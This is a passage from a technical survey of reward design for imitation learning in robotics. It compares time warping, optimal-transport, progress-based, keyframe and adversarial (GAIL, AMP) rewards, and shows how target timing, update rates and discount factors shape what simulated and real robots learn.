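A different problem with time warping is that an agent can stay stuck without further penalty. In the last row of the table, the agent is penalized for four missed frames. If it stayed at B for another hundred frames, the penalty would be the same, because all the extra frames match B. An agent that moves on is penalized slightly for each position it passes through between the recorded ones. Huey and colleagues construct a case in which an agent stuck at the second stage earns as much reward as one that finishes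 the task. In their experiments, agents with a time-warping reward scored almost nothing.

### When later rewards spoil the earlier steps

An agent can fail at some tasks even when it acts in a sensible order. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a basketball and drop it into a basket. The task comes from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, and the reward came from optimal transport on video frames. The arm quickly learned to grasp the ball when the goal was only the opening part of the demonstration, but when the goal was the whole demonstration, it swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket.

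The sweeping arm does badly for a few steps, but then its gripper follows the expert's path and most of each image matches the expert's. During exploration, the arm sometimes picks up the ball. It gets more reward at first, but then usually drops the ball or fails to carry it to the basket, so its later frames match poorly. Training therefore gives lifting the ball a lower estimated return than pushing it away, and the arm rarely tries lifting again. Liu, Dong and colleagues call this *progress dependency*, meaning that the agent has to master the earlier behaviour before it can learn the later one properly. A hand-written reward would normally avoid the problem by rewarding the later steps only while the gripper holds the ball.

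Their remedy is to make the agent short-sighted at first. If the agent can already follow the first k steps of the demonstration, they set the discount factor to

γ = 0.2^(1/k)

With k = 10, γ is about 0.85, so a reward ten steps away counts a fifth as much as an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps away hardly counts. With k = 100, γ is 0.98.

To find k, they look up the nearest expert frame for each of the agent's frames and count how many of these are in order. If the nearest frames are 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, the longest increasing series has five members, such as 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. When the agent's series is at least 90% as long as the shortest one between two expert demonstrations, k goes up by one.

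With ten demonstrations per task, this method had the highest final success rate on seven of nine Meta-World tasks and learned faster on eight. It also did better than four fixed discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99. Fu and colleagues later repeated the comparison under harder conditions, with two demonstrations and a goal that moved between episodes, and added a method of their own:

| Reward | Success on basketball | Average over nine tasks |
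|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport, γ = 0.99 | 0% | 28% |
| Optimal transport, γ = 0.9 | 77% | 36% |
| Optimal transport, adaptive γ | 42% | 36% |
| Temporal optimal transport | 94% | 61% |

The basketball result with γ = 0.9 supports the diagnosis, since the arm learned the task once distant rewards counted for less. But the adaptive schedule did no better on average than fixing γ at 0.9. The basketball results for these two methods varied so much among the five runs that the gap between 77% and 42% is weak evidence that either is better.

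*DeepMimic* addresses a similar difficulty by starting episodes at random moments of the clip. The character gains reward from jumping into a backflip only if it can already land, and the random starts let it practise the landing before it has mastered the jump. Starting the arm with the ball already in its gripper might help in the same way, but a video doesn't contain the full simulator state needed to do this.

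### Allowing some slack, or only the order

*Temporal optimal transport*, the best method in the table, lets each agent frame match only expert frames within a fixed number of steps of it. It also compares short runs of frames instead of single ones. Fu and colleagues got worse results when they removed either change. A medium-sized window worked best, since a narrow one gives the agent little information and a wide one again lets frames match out of order.

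The window makes the target depend on time again, with some tolerance, and Fu and colleagues say they assume the agent moves at about the expert's speed. Huey and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't by keeping the first fifth of each Meta-World demonstration at its original speed and making the rest five to ten times faster. On average over ten tasks, agents with the temporal reward collected only 11% of the expert's return. In one door-opening example, the agent spent equal time on every frame of the video, opened the door too slowly and ran out of time.

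Their own reward, ORCA, requires the right order but no particular timing. For every frame j of the demonstration, it keeps a score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent has covered frames 1 to j in order so far. At each step of the agent, it updates these scores from the first frame to the last:

new score for frame j = the larger of (old score for frame j) and (new score for the frame before it × match with frame j)

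The match is an exponential kernel applied to the distance between the agent's current image and frame j. The first term lets the agent keep the credit it has already earned. The second gives credit for frame j only in proportion to the credit for all the frames before it. The reward at time t is the coverage of every frame except the last, multiplied by how well the agent matches the last frame at that time. The agent therefore earns more reward by reaching the last frame early and staying there.

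On the sped-up demonstrations, agents with this reward reached 50% of the expert's return. Agents with a much simpler rule, which marks each frame as reached once the agent comes within a set distance of it, reached 16%, also more than with the temporal reward.

ORCA can also fail, as Huey and colleagues found in a task where the arm must pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. The arm went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. It had started close enough to the stick to get partial credit for the early frames, and it could get the rest by pushing. To prevent this, they train first with the temporal reward, so that the agent spends time on every stage, and then switch to ORCA. When the timing of the demonstrations was suitable, this raised the average return from 33% to 57% of the expert's. On four arm-raising tasks with a simulated humanoid, where the temporal reward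 almost always failed, training with it first made the final result worse.

A reward like this depends on what the agent has already done, which can't be fully determined from the state of its body or the time. Huey and colleagues gave their Meta-World policies the fraction of the episode that had passed, but no record of which frames they had covered. The scene often shows what the agent has done, for instance when the stick is in the gripper.

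### Rewarding progress through a video

All the rewards so far compare the agent with particular frames. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, instead train a network to estimate how much progress lies between two images. They show it pairs of frames from expert videos, and it learns to predict

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

where u and v are the positions of the two frames in a video of T frames. If the second frame comes from earlier in the video, d is negative, so the network also learns what going backwards looks like. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is the predicted d between the agent's previous image and its current one.

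This removes the incentive to wait. A tracking reward gives the agent credit for every step it spends in a good pose, but here it gets about zero for standing still. If the predictions are consistent, an agent that goes forward and then back gains nothing overall.

Liu, Wen and colleagues used 100 videos per task and added a signal for completing the task. Their agents did better than every other method in the comparison on nine of ten Meta-World tasks, including basketball, and reached nearly perfect success on nine within 200,000 steps. They also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine tasks. These figures are not comparable with those above, because the earlier methods had between one and ten demonstrations and no signal for success.

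TimeRewarder also seems less likely to reward a movement that only looks right. In one attempt at opening a window, the arm made the opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle. Two earlier progress-based rewards counted this as progress, while TimeRewarder's estimate rose only when the arm made contact. When Liu, Wen and colleagues left out the backward pairs, success fell sharply on the basketball and stick tasks because the network then scored failed grasps as partial progress.

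The method cannot tell apart two moments that look the same. A hand reaching into a drawer and one withdrawing from it may produce identical images. If the first is four steps from the end and the second is one step from it, the network predicts about 2.5 steps for both. Liu, Wen and colleagues name back-and-forth motion as a weakness and suggest using several past frames as input. That would separate reaching from withdrawing, but a steady walk would remain difficult because its tenth cycle looks just like its third. The reward also does little to constrain style, because any way of advancing through the task counts as progress.

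### Letting the policy set the pace

Another approach keeps the tracking reward but lets the policy adjust the timing of the targets. Huang and colleagues do this in AdaMimic, which adapts a single recorded motion to new conditions, such as a longer jump. They move the landing point in the recording, but a longer jump usually needs more time in the air, and with fixed timing the target would still be a landing at the recorded moment.

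In the first stage of training, the policy follows a fixed clock. It is rewarded for the robot's position in the room only at a few keyframes, such as take-off and landing, but for the robot's pose at every step. In the second stage, this policy is frozen and two additions are trained. One makes each phase step longer or shorter, and the other corrects the robot's movements to suit the new pace. After training, the robot stayed in the air longer on longer jumps.

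In simulation, the additions cut the average position error at the keyframes from 200 to 95 mm and the error in body pose from 43 to 30 mm. The success rate hardly changed, at 87% compared with 86%. On a real humanoid robot, both versions succeeded in 29 of 30 trials close to the original motion. In 30 trials further from it, the version with the additions succeeded 28 times and the fixed clock 22 times.

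The second addition also corrects movements, so these results do not show that the flexible clock alone was responsible. Other results in the paper suggest the clock can increase error. When Huang and colleagues gave an adjustable clock to a *DeepMimic*-style tracker that had to match every frame of the edited recording, the tracker's keyframe error rose from 134 to 183 mm. They think a varying pace makes training harder, which is why they train in two stages.

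An agent that controls its own clock might also slow it down where tracking is easy, to collect more reward. Suppose a two-second clip has an easy first half, in which the agent earns 0.95 per step, and a hard second half, in which it earns 0.5. At fifty steps a second, the undiscounted total is 72.5. If the agent ran the clock at a quarter of normal speed through the easy half, that half would last four seconds instead of one, and the total would rise to 215.

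Huang and colleagues do not report that this happened. Their limits keep the clock at a quarter of its normal speed or faster, and slowing down between keyframes earns none of the position reward. The closest thing to an observed case is the stalling that Huey and colleagues describe for time warping, where the matching rule, not the agent, lets time stop.

Tian and colleagues add a deadline to their tennis policy, which speeds up or slows down the reference swing and gets an extra reward if the swing reaches the moment of impact on time. They draw the deadline at random, between half the recorded time and the full recorded time, so one recorded swing can be used for balls that arrive up to twice as soon. They also limit how fast the reference swing can play, since it would otherwise require joint speeds that the robot cannot reach.

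*PhaseSync-Exo* (2026), a controller for a powered exoskeleton, uses a mechanism separate from the policy to synchronise the reference gait with the wearer. The policy only has to follow that gait. The target can therefore pause when the wearer hesitates, but the policy cannot slow it down to earn more reward.

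## How often should the target change?

A recording with 30 frames a second can supply up to 30 targets a second. The target can change at every step, or it can stay in place for a whole second while the agent works towards it. A designer might change it less often to simplify the task or give the agent some freedom, but a perfect copy of the demonstration can then score very low, depending on what the designer does with the gaps between targets.

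### Four rates in one training run

The *recording rate* is the number of frames per second in the demonstration, and the *target update rate* is how often the agent's target changes. The *policy rate* is how often the agent chooses an action, and the *physics rate* is how often the simulator recalculates forces and movements. The physics rate is usually the highest of the four because contact forces can change within milliseconds.

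All four appear in Human2Sim2Robot, which rewards a robot hand only for how the object moves. In *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025) film a person at 30 Hz, run the policy at 15 Hz and simulate the physics at 120 Hz, so each action lasts eight physics steps. The target has to skip every other frame to play the demonstration at its original speed.

Humanoid trackers tend to use higher rates. *Holosoma-Tracker* (2026) runs its reference trajectory and policy at 50 Hz and its physics at 200 Hz, and *OmniTrack* (2026) uses the same policy and physics rates. *RobotKeyframing* (Zargarbashi, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also uses these policy and physics rates for a four-legged robot, but places the targets half a second to a second apart.

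| Rates in Hz | Recording | Target update | Policy | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues | 30 | 15 | 15 | 120 |
| *Holosoma-Tracker* | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | 50 (resampled) | 1 to 2 | 50 | 200 |

Updating the target faster than the policy rate is not useful, because the environment computes only one reward per policy step. A target that is set and replaced between two steps never affects the reward.

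### What holding a target does to the reward

Suppose the target changes only once every D steps. The simplest way to fill the gap is to hold the last target. At step t, the reward then compares the agent with frame

⌊t/D⌋ · D

where the brackets mean rounding down. With D = 3, the agent faces frame 0 for three steps, then frame 3 for three steps, then frame 6.

An object that slides across a table at 0.3 metres per second moves 2 cm per step when the policy acts at 15 Hz. The reward of Lum and colleagues is exp(−10·d), where d is the sum of the distances of three anchor points from their targets. Sliding moves all three points equally, so every 2 cm between the object and its target adds 6 cm to d. The figures below are calculated from that formula and are not measurements from the paper.

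With D = 3, an object that copies the demonstration exactly is level with the held target at the first step, 2 cm past it at the second and 4 cm past it at the third. It earns 1, exp(−0.6) = 0.55 and exp(−1.2) = 0.30, an average of 0.62. For any D, the average is

(1/D) · (1 − e^(−0.6·D)) / (1 − e^(−0.6))

Now suppose the object waits at each waypoint until the target changes, then moves to the next at 0.9 metres per second, three times the demonstrated speed.

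| Target changes | Exact copy of the demonstration | Wait, then move at 0.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| every step | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| every 3 steps (5 times a second) | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| every 5 steps (3 times a second) | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| every 15 steps (once a second) | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The demonstrated movement no longer earns the highest reward. With D = 3, stopping and starting earns a perfect score, and with D = 15 it earns five times as much as the smooth slide the person performed. A penalty on abrupt actions would reduce this advantage, but the wrong movement would still earn the higher tracking reward.

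Holding the target also rewards lateness. The held target is always a current or past frame, (D − 1)/2 steps old on average. With D = 3, a smooth slide that runs one step behind the demonstration averages 0.70, which is higher than the average for a slide that is exactly on time. Holding the upcoming frame would instead reward being early.

Early termination can make this worse. Lum and colleagues end an episode when d exceeds 25 cm. In the example, an object that exactly copies the demonstration crosses that limit five steps after a target change, so the episode would end early if D were 6 or more. With D = 15, the waypoints are 30 cm apart, so to stay within the limit before and after a target change, the object would have to move more than 13 cm in a single step, at about 2 metres per second.

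### Interpolating between targets

Designers can avoid these jumps by moving the target steadily from one waypoint to the next. If the waypoints are frames a and b, the target a fraction s of the way between them is

(1 − s) · frame a + s · frame b

Rotations need spherical linear interpolation, a version of this formula that follows the shortest turn. For the sliding object, the interpolated target matches the demonstration at every step, however far apart the waypoints are.

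An interpolated target moves in a straight line between waypoints, so it cuts inside a curved path. If a hand draws a circle with a radius of 30 cm once a second, and there are five waypoints a second, the interpolated target strays up to 5.7 cm from the true path, while a held target falls up to 35 cm behind the hand. With ten waypoints a second, the figures are 1.5 cm and 19 cm. Halving the time between waypoints roughly halves the error of a held target but quarters that of an interpolated one. The error from holding grows with the speed of the movement, and the error from interpolation grows with its acceleration, so a slow update rate is safe for a steady reach but not for a punch.

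Interpolation, like a preview of future targets, requires the next waypoint in advance, so copying a live demonstration again involves a delay. It also can't recover anything that happened between two waypoints. If a foot steps over a brick and the waypoints record only the foot's positions before and after, the straight line between them goes through the brick.

### The plate that has to go to the wall

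Lum and colleagues tested four kinds of target on one simulated task, with three training runs for each. A plate lies flat on a table, and in that position it is too large for the robot hand to grasp. In the demonstration, a person tips the plate up against a box that serves as a wall, lifts it and puts it in a dish rack.

| Target used in the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Every frame of the demonstration | Highest average reward and fastest learning |
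| Downsampled: one frame held for D steps | Learned the task, but more slowly and with jerky movements |
| Straight interpolation from the first pose to the last | Got stuck trying to lift the plate directly |
| Final pose only | Got stuck in the same way |

The last two targets leave out the detour via the wall. An agent that pushes the plate towards the box moves it away from the target, so its reward falls and stays low for a long time before it can grasp the plate. Agents trained on these targets moved the plate greedily towards its goal in the air and never explored using the wall.

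The third row doesn't show that interpolation is harmful, because that version used only two waypoints. A third waypoint with the plate upright against the box would have restored the detour. The experiment didn't test sparse waypoints joined by interpolation, so its results can't separate the effect of having fewer targets from the effect of holding each one fixed.

Lum and colleagues attribute the slower learning with the downsampled target to a weaker signal, and the jerky movements to waypoints that jump suddenly. The sliding example supports the second explanation, since a held target rewards jumping. The description of the experiment gives no value for D, so it is hard to say how coarse the target was.

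The average rewards may also not be directly comparable. If each curve shows the reward that its own agents trained on, the downsampled version could score lower partly because even an agent that does the task well can't match its target at every step. In the final-pose version, turning the plate from flat to upright moves an anchor point by 28 cm, beyond the usual limit of 25 cm, so Lum and colleagues presumably relaxed the rule for ending episodes. The difference between learning the task and getting stuck is much stronger evidence than the heights of the curves.

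### When the frames are too close together

More frames per second are not always better. Recordings contain noise, and when trackers calculate target velocities from neighbouring frames, closer frames magnify it. If each position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ, then at a recording rate of f frames per second the velocity error has a standard deviation of

√2 · σ · f

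A position error of 5 mm becomes a velocity error of 0.21 metres per second at 30 Hz and 0.85 metres per second at 120 Hz, so recording four times as often makes the velocities four times noisier.

Peng and van de Panne's reward includes the term exp(−10 × squared error) for the velocity of the centre of mass. A velocity error of 0.21 metres per second scores 0.64, and an error of 0.85 scores less than 0.001. An agent that moved smoothly along the true path would lose nearly the whole term and could recover it only by shaking in time with the noise.

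Velocity noise depends on the spacing of the measurements, not on the target update rate. Interpolating a 30 Hz recording to 120 targets a second keeps the noise at 0.21 metres per second, as does comparing frames that are four apart in a 120 Hz recording. Both remedies blur very fast events such as a heel striking the ground. The formula also assumes that the errors in neighbouring frames are unrelated. If a pose estimate drifts slowly instead, most of the error cancels in the subtraction.

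### The discount factor counts steps

Raising the policy rate without changing the discount factor γ makes the agent more short-sighted, because γ applies once per step. The table gives the weight of a reward one second away.

| Policy rate | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Hz | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| 30 Hz | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 60 Hz | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| 120 Hz | 0.000003 | 0.30 |

To keep the same foresight in seconds, a designer who changes the policy rate has to change γ as well:

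new γ = old γ ^ (old rate / new rate)

*DeepMimic* uses a discount factor of 0.95 at 30 Hz, which is equivalent to 0.987 at 120 Hz. A policy that acts more often also collects more rewards per second, so a one-off bonus has less weight relative to them. Multiplying the per-step reward by the length of a step corrects this.

Foresight matters more when targets are far apart in time. Suppose the target changes once a second, the policy acts at 60 Hz and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Just after a change, rewards for the next target carry at most 0.2% of their full weight, so the agent has almost no reason to prepare for that target until shortly before the next change. Lum and colleagues use γ = 0.998 at 15 Hz, so a reward ten seconds away keeps 74% of its weight. Their agent can therefore learn a slow first stage that is rewarded only later.

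Peng and van de Panne trained separate policies at 15, 30, 60 and 120 Hz to see how the policy rate affects tracking. Policies that commanded joint angles or velocities handled low rates best because a low-level controller keeps correcting the joints between decisions. Policies that set torques directly got worse faster as the rate fell. Simulated muscles did better at low rates than at high ones, which Peng and van de Panne could not explain. The paper lists one discount factor, 0.9. If it applied at all four rates, the faster policies also had a much shorter horizon in seconds, so the experiment mixes the effects of policy rate and horizon.

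### Rewarding the agent only at keyframes

Holding a target fixed causes problems because the reward keeps comparing the agent with an outdated frame. A designer who wants few targets can instead give no tracking reward between them. In AdaMimic, Huang and colleagues do this for the robot's position in the room, and Zargarbashi and colleagues do it for all their targets.

Each keyframe can specify the robot's position, orientation, joint angles or any mixture of these, along with the time at which the robot should reach them. A policy handles up to five keyframes. The goal reward uses exponential kernels at the exact time step of a keyframe and is zero at every other step, so it allows the robot to take any route at any pace between keyframes. Two other groups of rewards apply at every step. One favours smooth movement, and the other favours movement that a trained network cannot distinguish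 from about 20 minutes of recorded and animated motion, most of it captured from dogs.

This mixture is hard to balance. If a keyframe is T steps away, the expected return contains one goal reward, discounted by γ^T, and about T style rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of equal size, the style rewards outweigh the goal reward by about 30 to 1 when the keyframe is 25 steps away and by about 170 to 1 when it is 100 steps away. Because the spacing varies between episodes, no fixed weight suits them all.

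Zargarbashi and colleagues solve this with several *critics*, the networks that estimate the expected return. Each group of rewards gets its own critic, which is used to calculate an *advantage*, meaning how much better an action turned out than expected. They rescale each group's advantages to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before adding them:

total advantage = Σ w_i · (A_i − mean of A_i) / (standard deviation of A_i)

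After rescaling, it no longer matters how often a group produces rewards or how large they are. The weights were 0.5 for goals, 0.5 for style and 0.1 for smoothness.

To test this, they tuned a version with one critic and a version with several critics on keyframes 25 to 50 steps apart. They then trained both on gaps of 50 to 75 and 75 to 100 steps without retuning the weights. Learning stayed about as fast with several critics, but with one critic the rewards rose much later when the gaps were longer. This is good evidence that separate critics reduce the need for tuning, though a single critic might have learned as fast if its weights had been retuned for each spacing.

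In simulation, the trained robot came within 2 to 5 cm of walking keyframes and within 12 cm of a jumping keyframe, with joint angles about 2 to 5° off. With a policy that received all the keyframes, the robot could also prepare for later ones. It turned towards the second keyframe before reaching the first, and it reached the second more accurately than with a policy that received only the next keyframe.

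Sparse targets also make it easy to set a target that the robot can't reach in time. In one test, the second keyframe lay 1.1 metres away around a corner. The robot missed it by 6 cm on average when it had a full second to get there, but by 33 cm when it had half a second. It didn't fall when the timing was infeasible. A dense recording of a real animal shows that some body managed the movement in the time, but a keyframe typed in by a designer doesn't.

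Without the style reward, movement between keyframes would be nearly unconstrained. *BFMTrack* (Rupf, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) also sets the reward to zero between keyframes, so every movement that passes through the keyframes is a valid solution. It starts from a policy that can already perform many human-like behaviours, each selected by a list of numbers, and searches for the sequence of lists that best reaches the keyframes. The search begins with values interpolated smoothly between the keyframes and tries variations that change slowly over time, which keeps the policy from switching between unrelated behaviours in the gaps.

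Targets don't have to be evenly spaced either. Jenelten and colleagues contrast their foot reward, which is given only when a foot should be on the ground, with earlier work that rewarded the position of the body at an arbitrary time. A foot's exact position matters a great deal when it lands on a stepping stone but very little while it is in the air. When there are only a few targets, placing them at the moments that matter seems better than sampling the recording at regular intervals, but a person or a planner has to identify those moments.

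### Hiding the targets but keeping the reward

A designer can give the policy sparse observations of the target, such as an occasional keyframe, and still use a dense reward for matching every frame in between. This is possible because the reward is needed only during training, when the whole reference trajectory is usually available, while the policy needs its input whenever the robot acts.

| | What the policy sees | When the reward compares it with the reference |
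|---|---|---|
| *Holosoma-Tracker* | Upcoming frames, refreshed at every step | Every step |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | Keyframes and the time left | Only at keyframes |
| PLAT (below) | Next keyframe and the time left | Every step, with an extra reward for keyframes |

In *PLAT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot this way. The policy receives one keyframe, between 1 and 50 steps ahead, and the time left to reach it. Fifty steps would take one second at 50 decisions a second, a common rate for this robot. When the time is up, the policy receives a new keyframe.

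Training has three stages. In the first, an expert policy learns ordinary tracking, with a new target at every step. In the second, a student policy acts in the simulator and learns to copy the action the expert would have taken in each state. Copying is difficult because the student is given only the end of the movement, without the intermediate targets the expert receives. A keyframe with the right foot forward, for example, could follow a step, a hop or a turn.

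To help the student, an encoder network processes all the frames up to the keyframe, including those hidden from the student, and a second network uses its output to produce a short code that describes the transition. A third network learns to predict the same code from the student's inputs alone. Training makes the two codes more similar, and Wang and colleagues then discard the first two networks. By that point the student has learned to infer a plausible transition from its current state, the keyframe and the deadline.

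The third stage freezes the student and uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that adjusts the code. The network is rewarded for tracking at every step and for reaching the keyframes on time, and penalized for rough movement.

In the main test, an attempt succeeds if the robot comes close enough to the keyframe within the last three steps before the deadline. The table shows results for gaps drawn at random between 1 and 50 steps.

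| Policy | Keyframes reached on time |
|---|---|
| PLAT, all three stages | 86.4% |
| Third stage corrects the actions instead of the code | 85.2% |
| First two stages only | 83.4% |
| First two stages, without the code | 75.6% |
| Third stage retrains the whole policy | 12.9% |
| SONIC, given only keyframes | 78.9% |
| Tracker trained directly by reinforcement learning | 76.3% |
| TWIST2, given only keyframes | 49.5% |

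Wang and colleagues also tested gaps of 1, 2 to 10, 11 to 25 and 26 to 50 steps separately. The tracker trained directly by reinforcement learning was competitive at short gaps, where the keyframe is almost the same as an ordinary target, but got noticeably worse as the gaps grew. PLAT kept a high success rate throughout.

SONIC and TWIST2 were built to follow dense references, and SONIC normally receives a series of future frames, so their results mostly show that a dense tracker doesn't work well with keyframes unless it is adapted. The PLAT variants are more informative. Learning the code from the hidden frames added about 8 percentage points, and the third stage added 3. The 1-point gap between correcting the code and correcting the actions is too small to mean much without several training runs.

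The collapse to 12.9% came from applying reinforcement learning to the whole policy, which destroyed what the student had learned from the expert even though the reward still included dense tracking. A good reward was apparently not enough to preserve the policy. PLAT still needs complete recordings and a dense expert for training, and removes the dense reference only from the robot's input.

### Plans that arrive slowly

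Sometimes the designer has no choice but to use sparse input. *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot whose policy runs at 50 Hz but gets its targets from a planner running at only 1 to 10 Hz. Each plan contains 20 waypoints for the head and hands, a tenth of a second apart. During training, a new plan arrives once a second.

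A plan like this goes out of date in space as well as in time. It gives target hand positions relative to the robot's body at the moment of planning. Half a second later, the robot has walked on, and the same numbers refer to a different place in the room. The robot can't correct them exactly without knowing how far it has moved.

Liu, Wang and colleagues give the policy the whole plan, the number of waypoint intervals since it arrived and a short history of the robot's own movements. The simulator has the true positions, so the reward can interpolate the waypoints to 50 Hz and measure the error at every step, relative to where the robot stood when the plan arrived. Drift within the second therefore lowers the reward, even though the policy never observes it directly. This policy succeeded in 98.9% of tests. A tracker designed for constant updates did equally well with constant updates, but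 its success rate fell to 89.9% with slow ones.

Targets can also disappear temporarily. In *Neural reservoir control of a soft bio-hybrid arm*, Naughton, Tekinalp and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated soft arm to follow a moving point, penalizing its squared distance from the point at every step. They then hid the point for 0.25 to 3 seconds at a time, so the arm had to rely on an estimate of the point's position.

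### Look-ahead goals for a robot hand

A robot hand that tracks one recording can learn to use a hammer but struggles if the nail is somewhere else. *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines dense tracking with sparse goals to make such skills adaptable. Its recordings run at 60 Hz and last a few seconds.

Every k steps, the policy receives a new goal, which is the pose that the wrist and the object should each have k steps later. The target that made the plate jerk was also held, but here the tracking reward still compares the hand and the object with the current frame at every step. Rushing to the goal and waiting there loses reward, so the best behaviour is still to copy the demonstration. The policy has no clock and must infer the pace from its own state and the distance to the goal. During training, the critic receives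 the full recording, which makes its estimates more reliable.

In the last stage of training, half of the simulated environments work like this. The other half, which train the same policy, start from disturbed positions and shift the goals away from the recording. In these, the object's motion earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and there is some guidance for the wrist but none for the fingers. Each time the object reaches a goal, a new one appears, which also gives the agent a reason to hurry from one nearby goal to the next.

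Kuang and colleagues tested the combination on 12 objects. For recorded motions, the table shows how much of the clip the policy completed before the object was more than 5 cm or 20° off. For random goals, it shows how many of ten successive goals the policy reached.

| Training environments | Trained motion | Similar new motions | Random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and goals | 97% | 80% | 52% |
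| Tracking only | 97% | 32% | 15% |
| Goals only | 8% | 10% | 4% |

Sparse goals alone were almost useless, even for reaching goals. Adding them to dense tracking didn't noticeably hurt performance on the trained motion, and it more than doubled progress on similar new ones. The goals-only version also had noisier starting positions and shifted targets, so the sparse reward alone doesn't explain its failure. But these harder conditions became useful once the policy could use the tracking reward to learn how to hold the object.

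Kuang and colleagues also trained policies on nine motions reconstructed from ordinary videos, in which the estimated object jittered and the fingers drifted. The policies followed these motions better than an existing tracker did, which the researchers attribute partly to the sparse goals. This is plausible because a policy that sees a new goal only every k steps has less jitter in its input, but they did not test the effect separately, and the reward still compared the hand with every noisy frame.

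## Can the comparison with the expert be learned instead of written by hand?

Designers of a tracking reward choose its weights and kernel widths by judgement or search, and settings that suit a walk may not suit a cartwheel. *Adversarial imitation* replaces much of the reward formula with a second neural network, the *discriminator*, which learns alongside the agent to tell the expert's movements from the agent's. The agent earns more reward when the discriminator classifies its movements as the expert's.

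### Two networks trained against each other

Training repeats a cycle in which the agent first acts in the simulator and the program stores its movements. The discriminator then trains on a mixture of these and the expert's recorded movements, learning to score the expert's high and the agent's low. Its score for each of the agent's movements determines the reward, which an ordinary algorithm such as PPO uses to update the policy. By the next cycle the most obvious differences have shrunk, so the discriminator has to detect subtler ones. At first it might only need to detect that the agent is falling over, and much later that the agent's ankles are a little stiff.

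Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced this scheme in 2016 as *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL). As Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) explain in *AMP*, the GAIL discriminator D(s, a) takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert. It minimises

−E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] − E_agent[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

and the agent's reward is

r = −log(1 − D(s, a))

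An action that the discriminator rates at 0.01 gets a reward of 0.01, and one that it rates at 0.9 gets 2.3. If the agent's behaviour becomes indistinguishable from the expert's, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 everywhere, which gives a reward of 0.69.

Motion capture contains no actions, so a discriminator trained on it has to work from states. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) compared discriminators with and without access to actions on a simple simulated walker and applied the method to a humanoid with 56 joint angles. According to Peng, Ma and colleagues, early adversarial systems still produced much lower-quality motion than tracking did.

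### Adversarial Motion Priors

Their own method, Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), closed much of that gap. Its discriminator scores the transition from one state s to the next state s′, and it minimises

E_recorded[ (D(s, s′) − 1)² ] + E_agent[ (D(s, s′) + 1)² ] + (w/2) · E_recorded[ ‖gradient of D‖² ]

It therefore aims for 1 on recorded transitions and −1 on the agent's. The last term, called a *gradient penalty*, discourages D from changing steeply around the recorded transitions. Its weight w is 10. The reward is

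r = max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D(s, s′) − 1)²)

which gives 0 for a score of −1, 0.75 for a score of 0 and 1 for a score of 1.

A little algebra shows what this reward favours. Without the gradient penalty, the best possible discriminator would output

D = (p_recorded − p_agent) / (p_recorded + p_agent)

where the two p's say how common a transition is in the recordings and in the agent's behaviour. A transition that is twice as common in the recordings as in the agent's behaviour scores 1/3 and earns 0.89. One that is half as common scores −1/3 and earns 0.56. The reward thus depends on how often the agent does something as well as on what it does. This is *distribution matching*: the agent should produce the same transitions as the expert in the same proportions, with no fixed time for any of them. An agent that managed this exactly would earn 0.75 at every step, not 1.

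The AMP discriminator receives joint rotations, speeds and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body, but not the time or the character's position in the room, so a character that walks perfectly but half a second late, or three metres to the left, loses no reward. The policy doesn't need a phase variable either.

### More freedom

Without a timetable, a designer can add a reward for a task and leave the agent to work out which movements to use. Peng, Ma and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, totalling a little over seven minutes, and trained it to move at speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. The task and style rewards had equal weight. The humanoid walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5, although nobody had labelled the clips or told it when to switch gaits. It scored 0.90 out of 1 on the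 task. With only walking clips, it never ran, and its score fell to 0.46.

In another task, it learned to walk up to a target and punch it. The clips showed people walking or punching, but never both.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, used AMP on a real four-legged robot. They replaced 13 hand-written style terms with a discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of motion from a German shepherd. The robot followed speed commands, changed gait as it sped up and departed from the recorded motion to make sharp turns. A policy they trained on the speed command alone moved by vibrating its legs, too violently to try on the robot.

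In simulation, the AMP policy also used less energy for the distance covered than a policy trained with the hand-written terms. The learned comparison may not be the reason, though. Li and colleagues argue in their survey that efficient or smooth movement often reflects the demonstrations rather than the algorithm. The policy with the hand-written terms had no dog motion to copy, and a tracking reward based on the same 4.5 seconds of motion might have saved energy too.

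### Less precision

The missing timetable makes AMP less accurate when the aim is to copy one clip. Peng, Ma and colleagues trained AMP and a *DeepMimic*-style tracker on 20 separate clips and measured the average distance between the joints' positions and the recorded ones, relative to the pelvis. They first aligned the motions with time warping so that AMP was not penalized for being early or late. The tracker still had the lower error on 18 clips, while AMP did better on a sideflip and a spin. On the humanoid walk, the tracker's error was 1.8 cm and AMP's was 3.0 cm. On the run, the errors were 2.8 cm and 7.5 cm.

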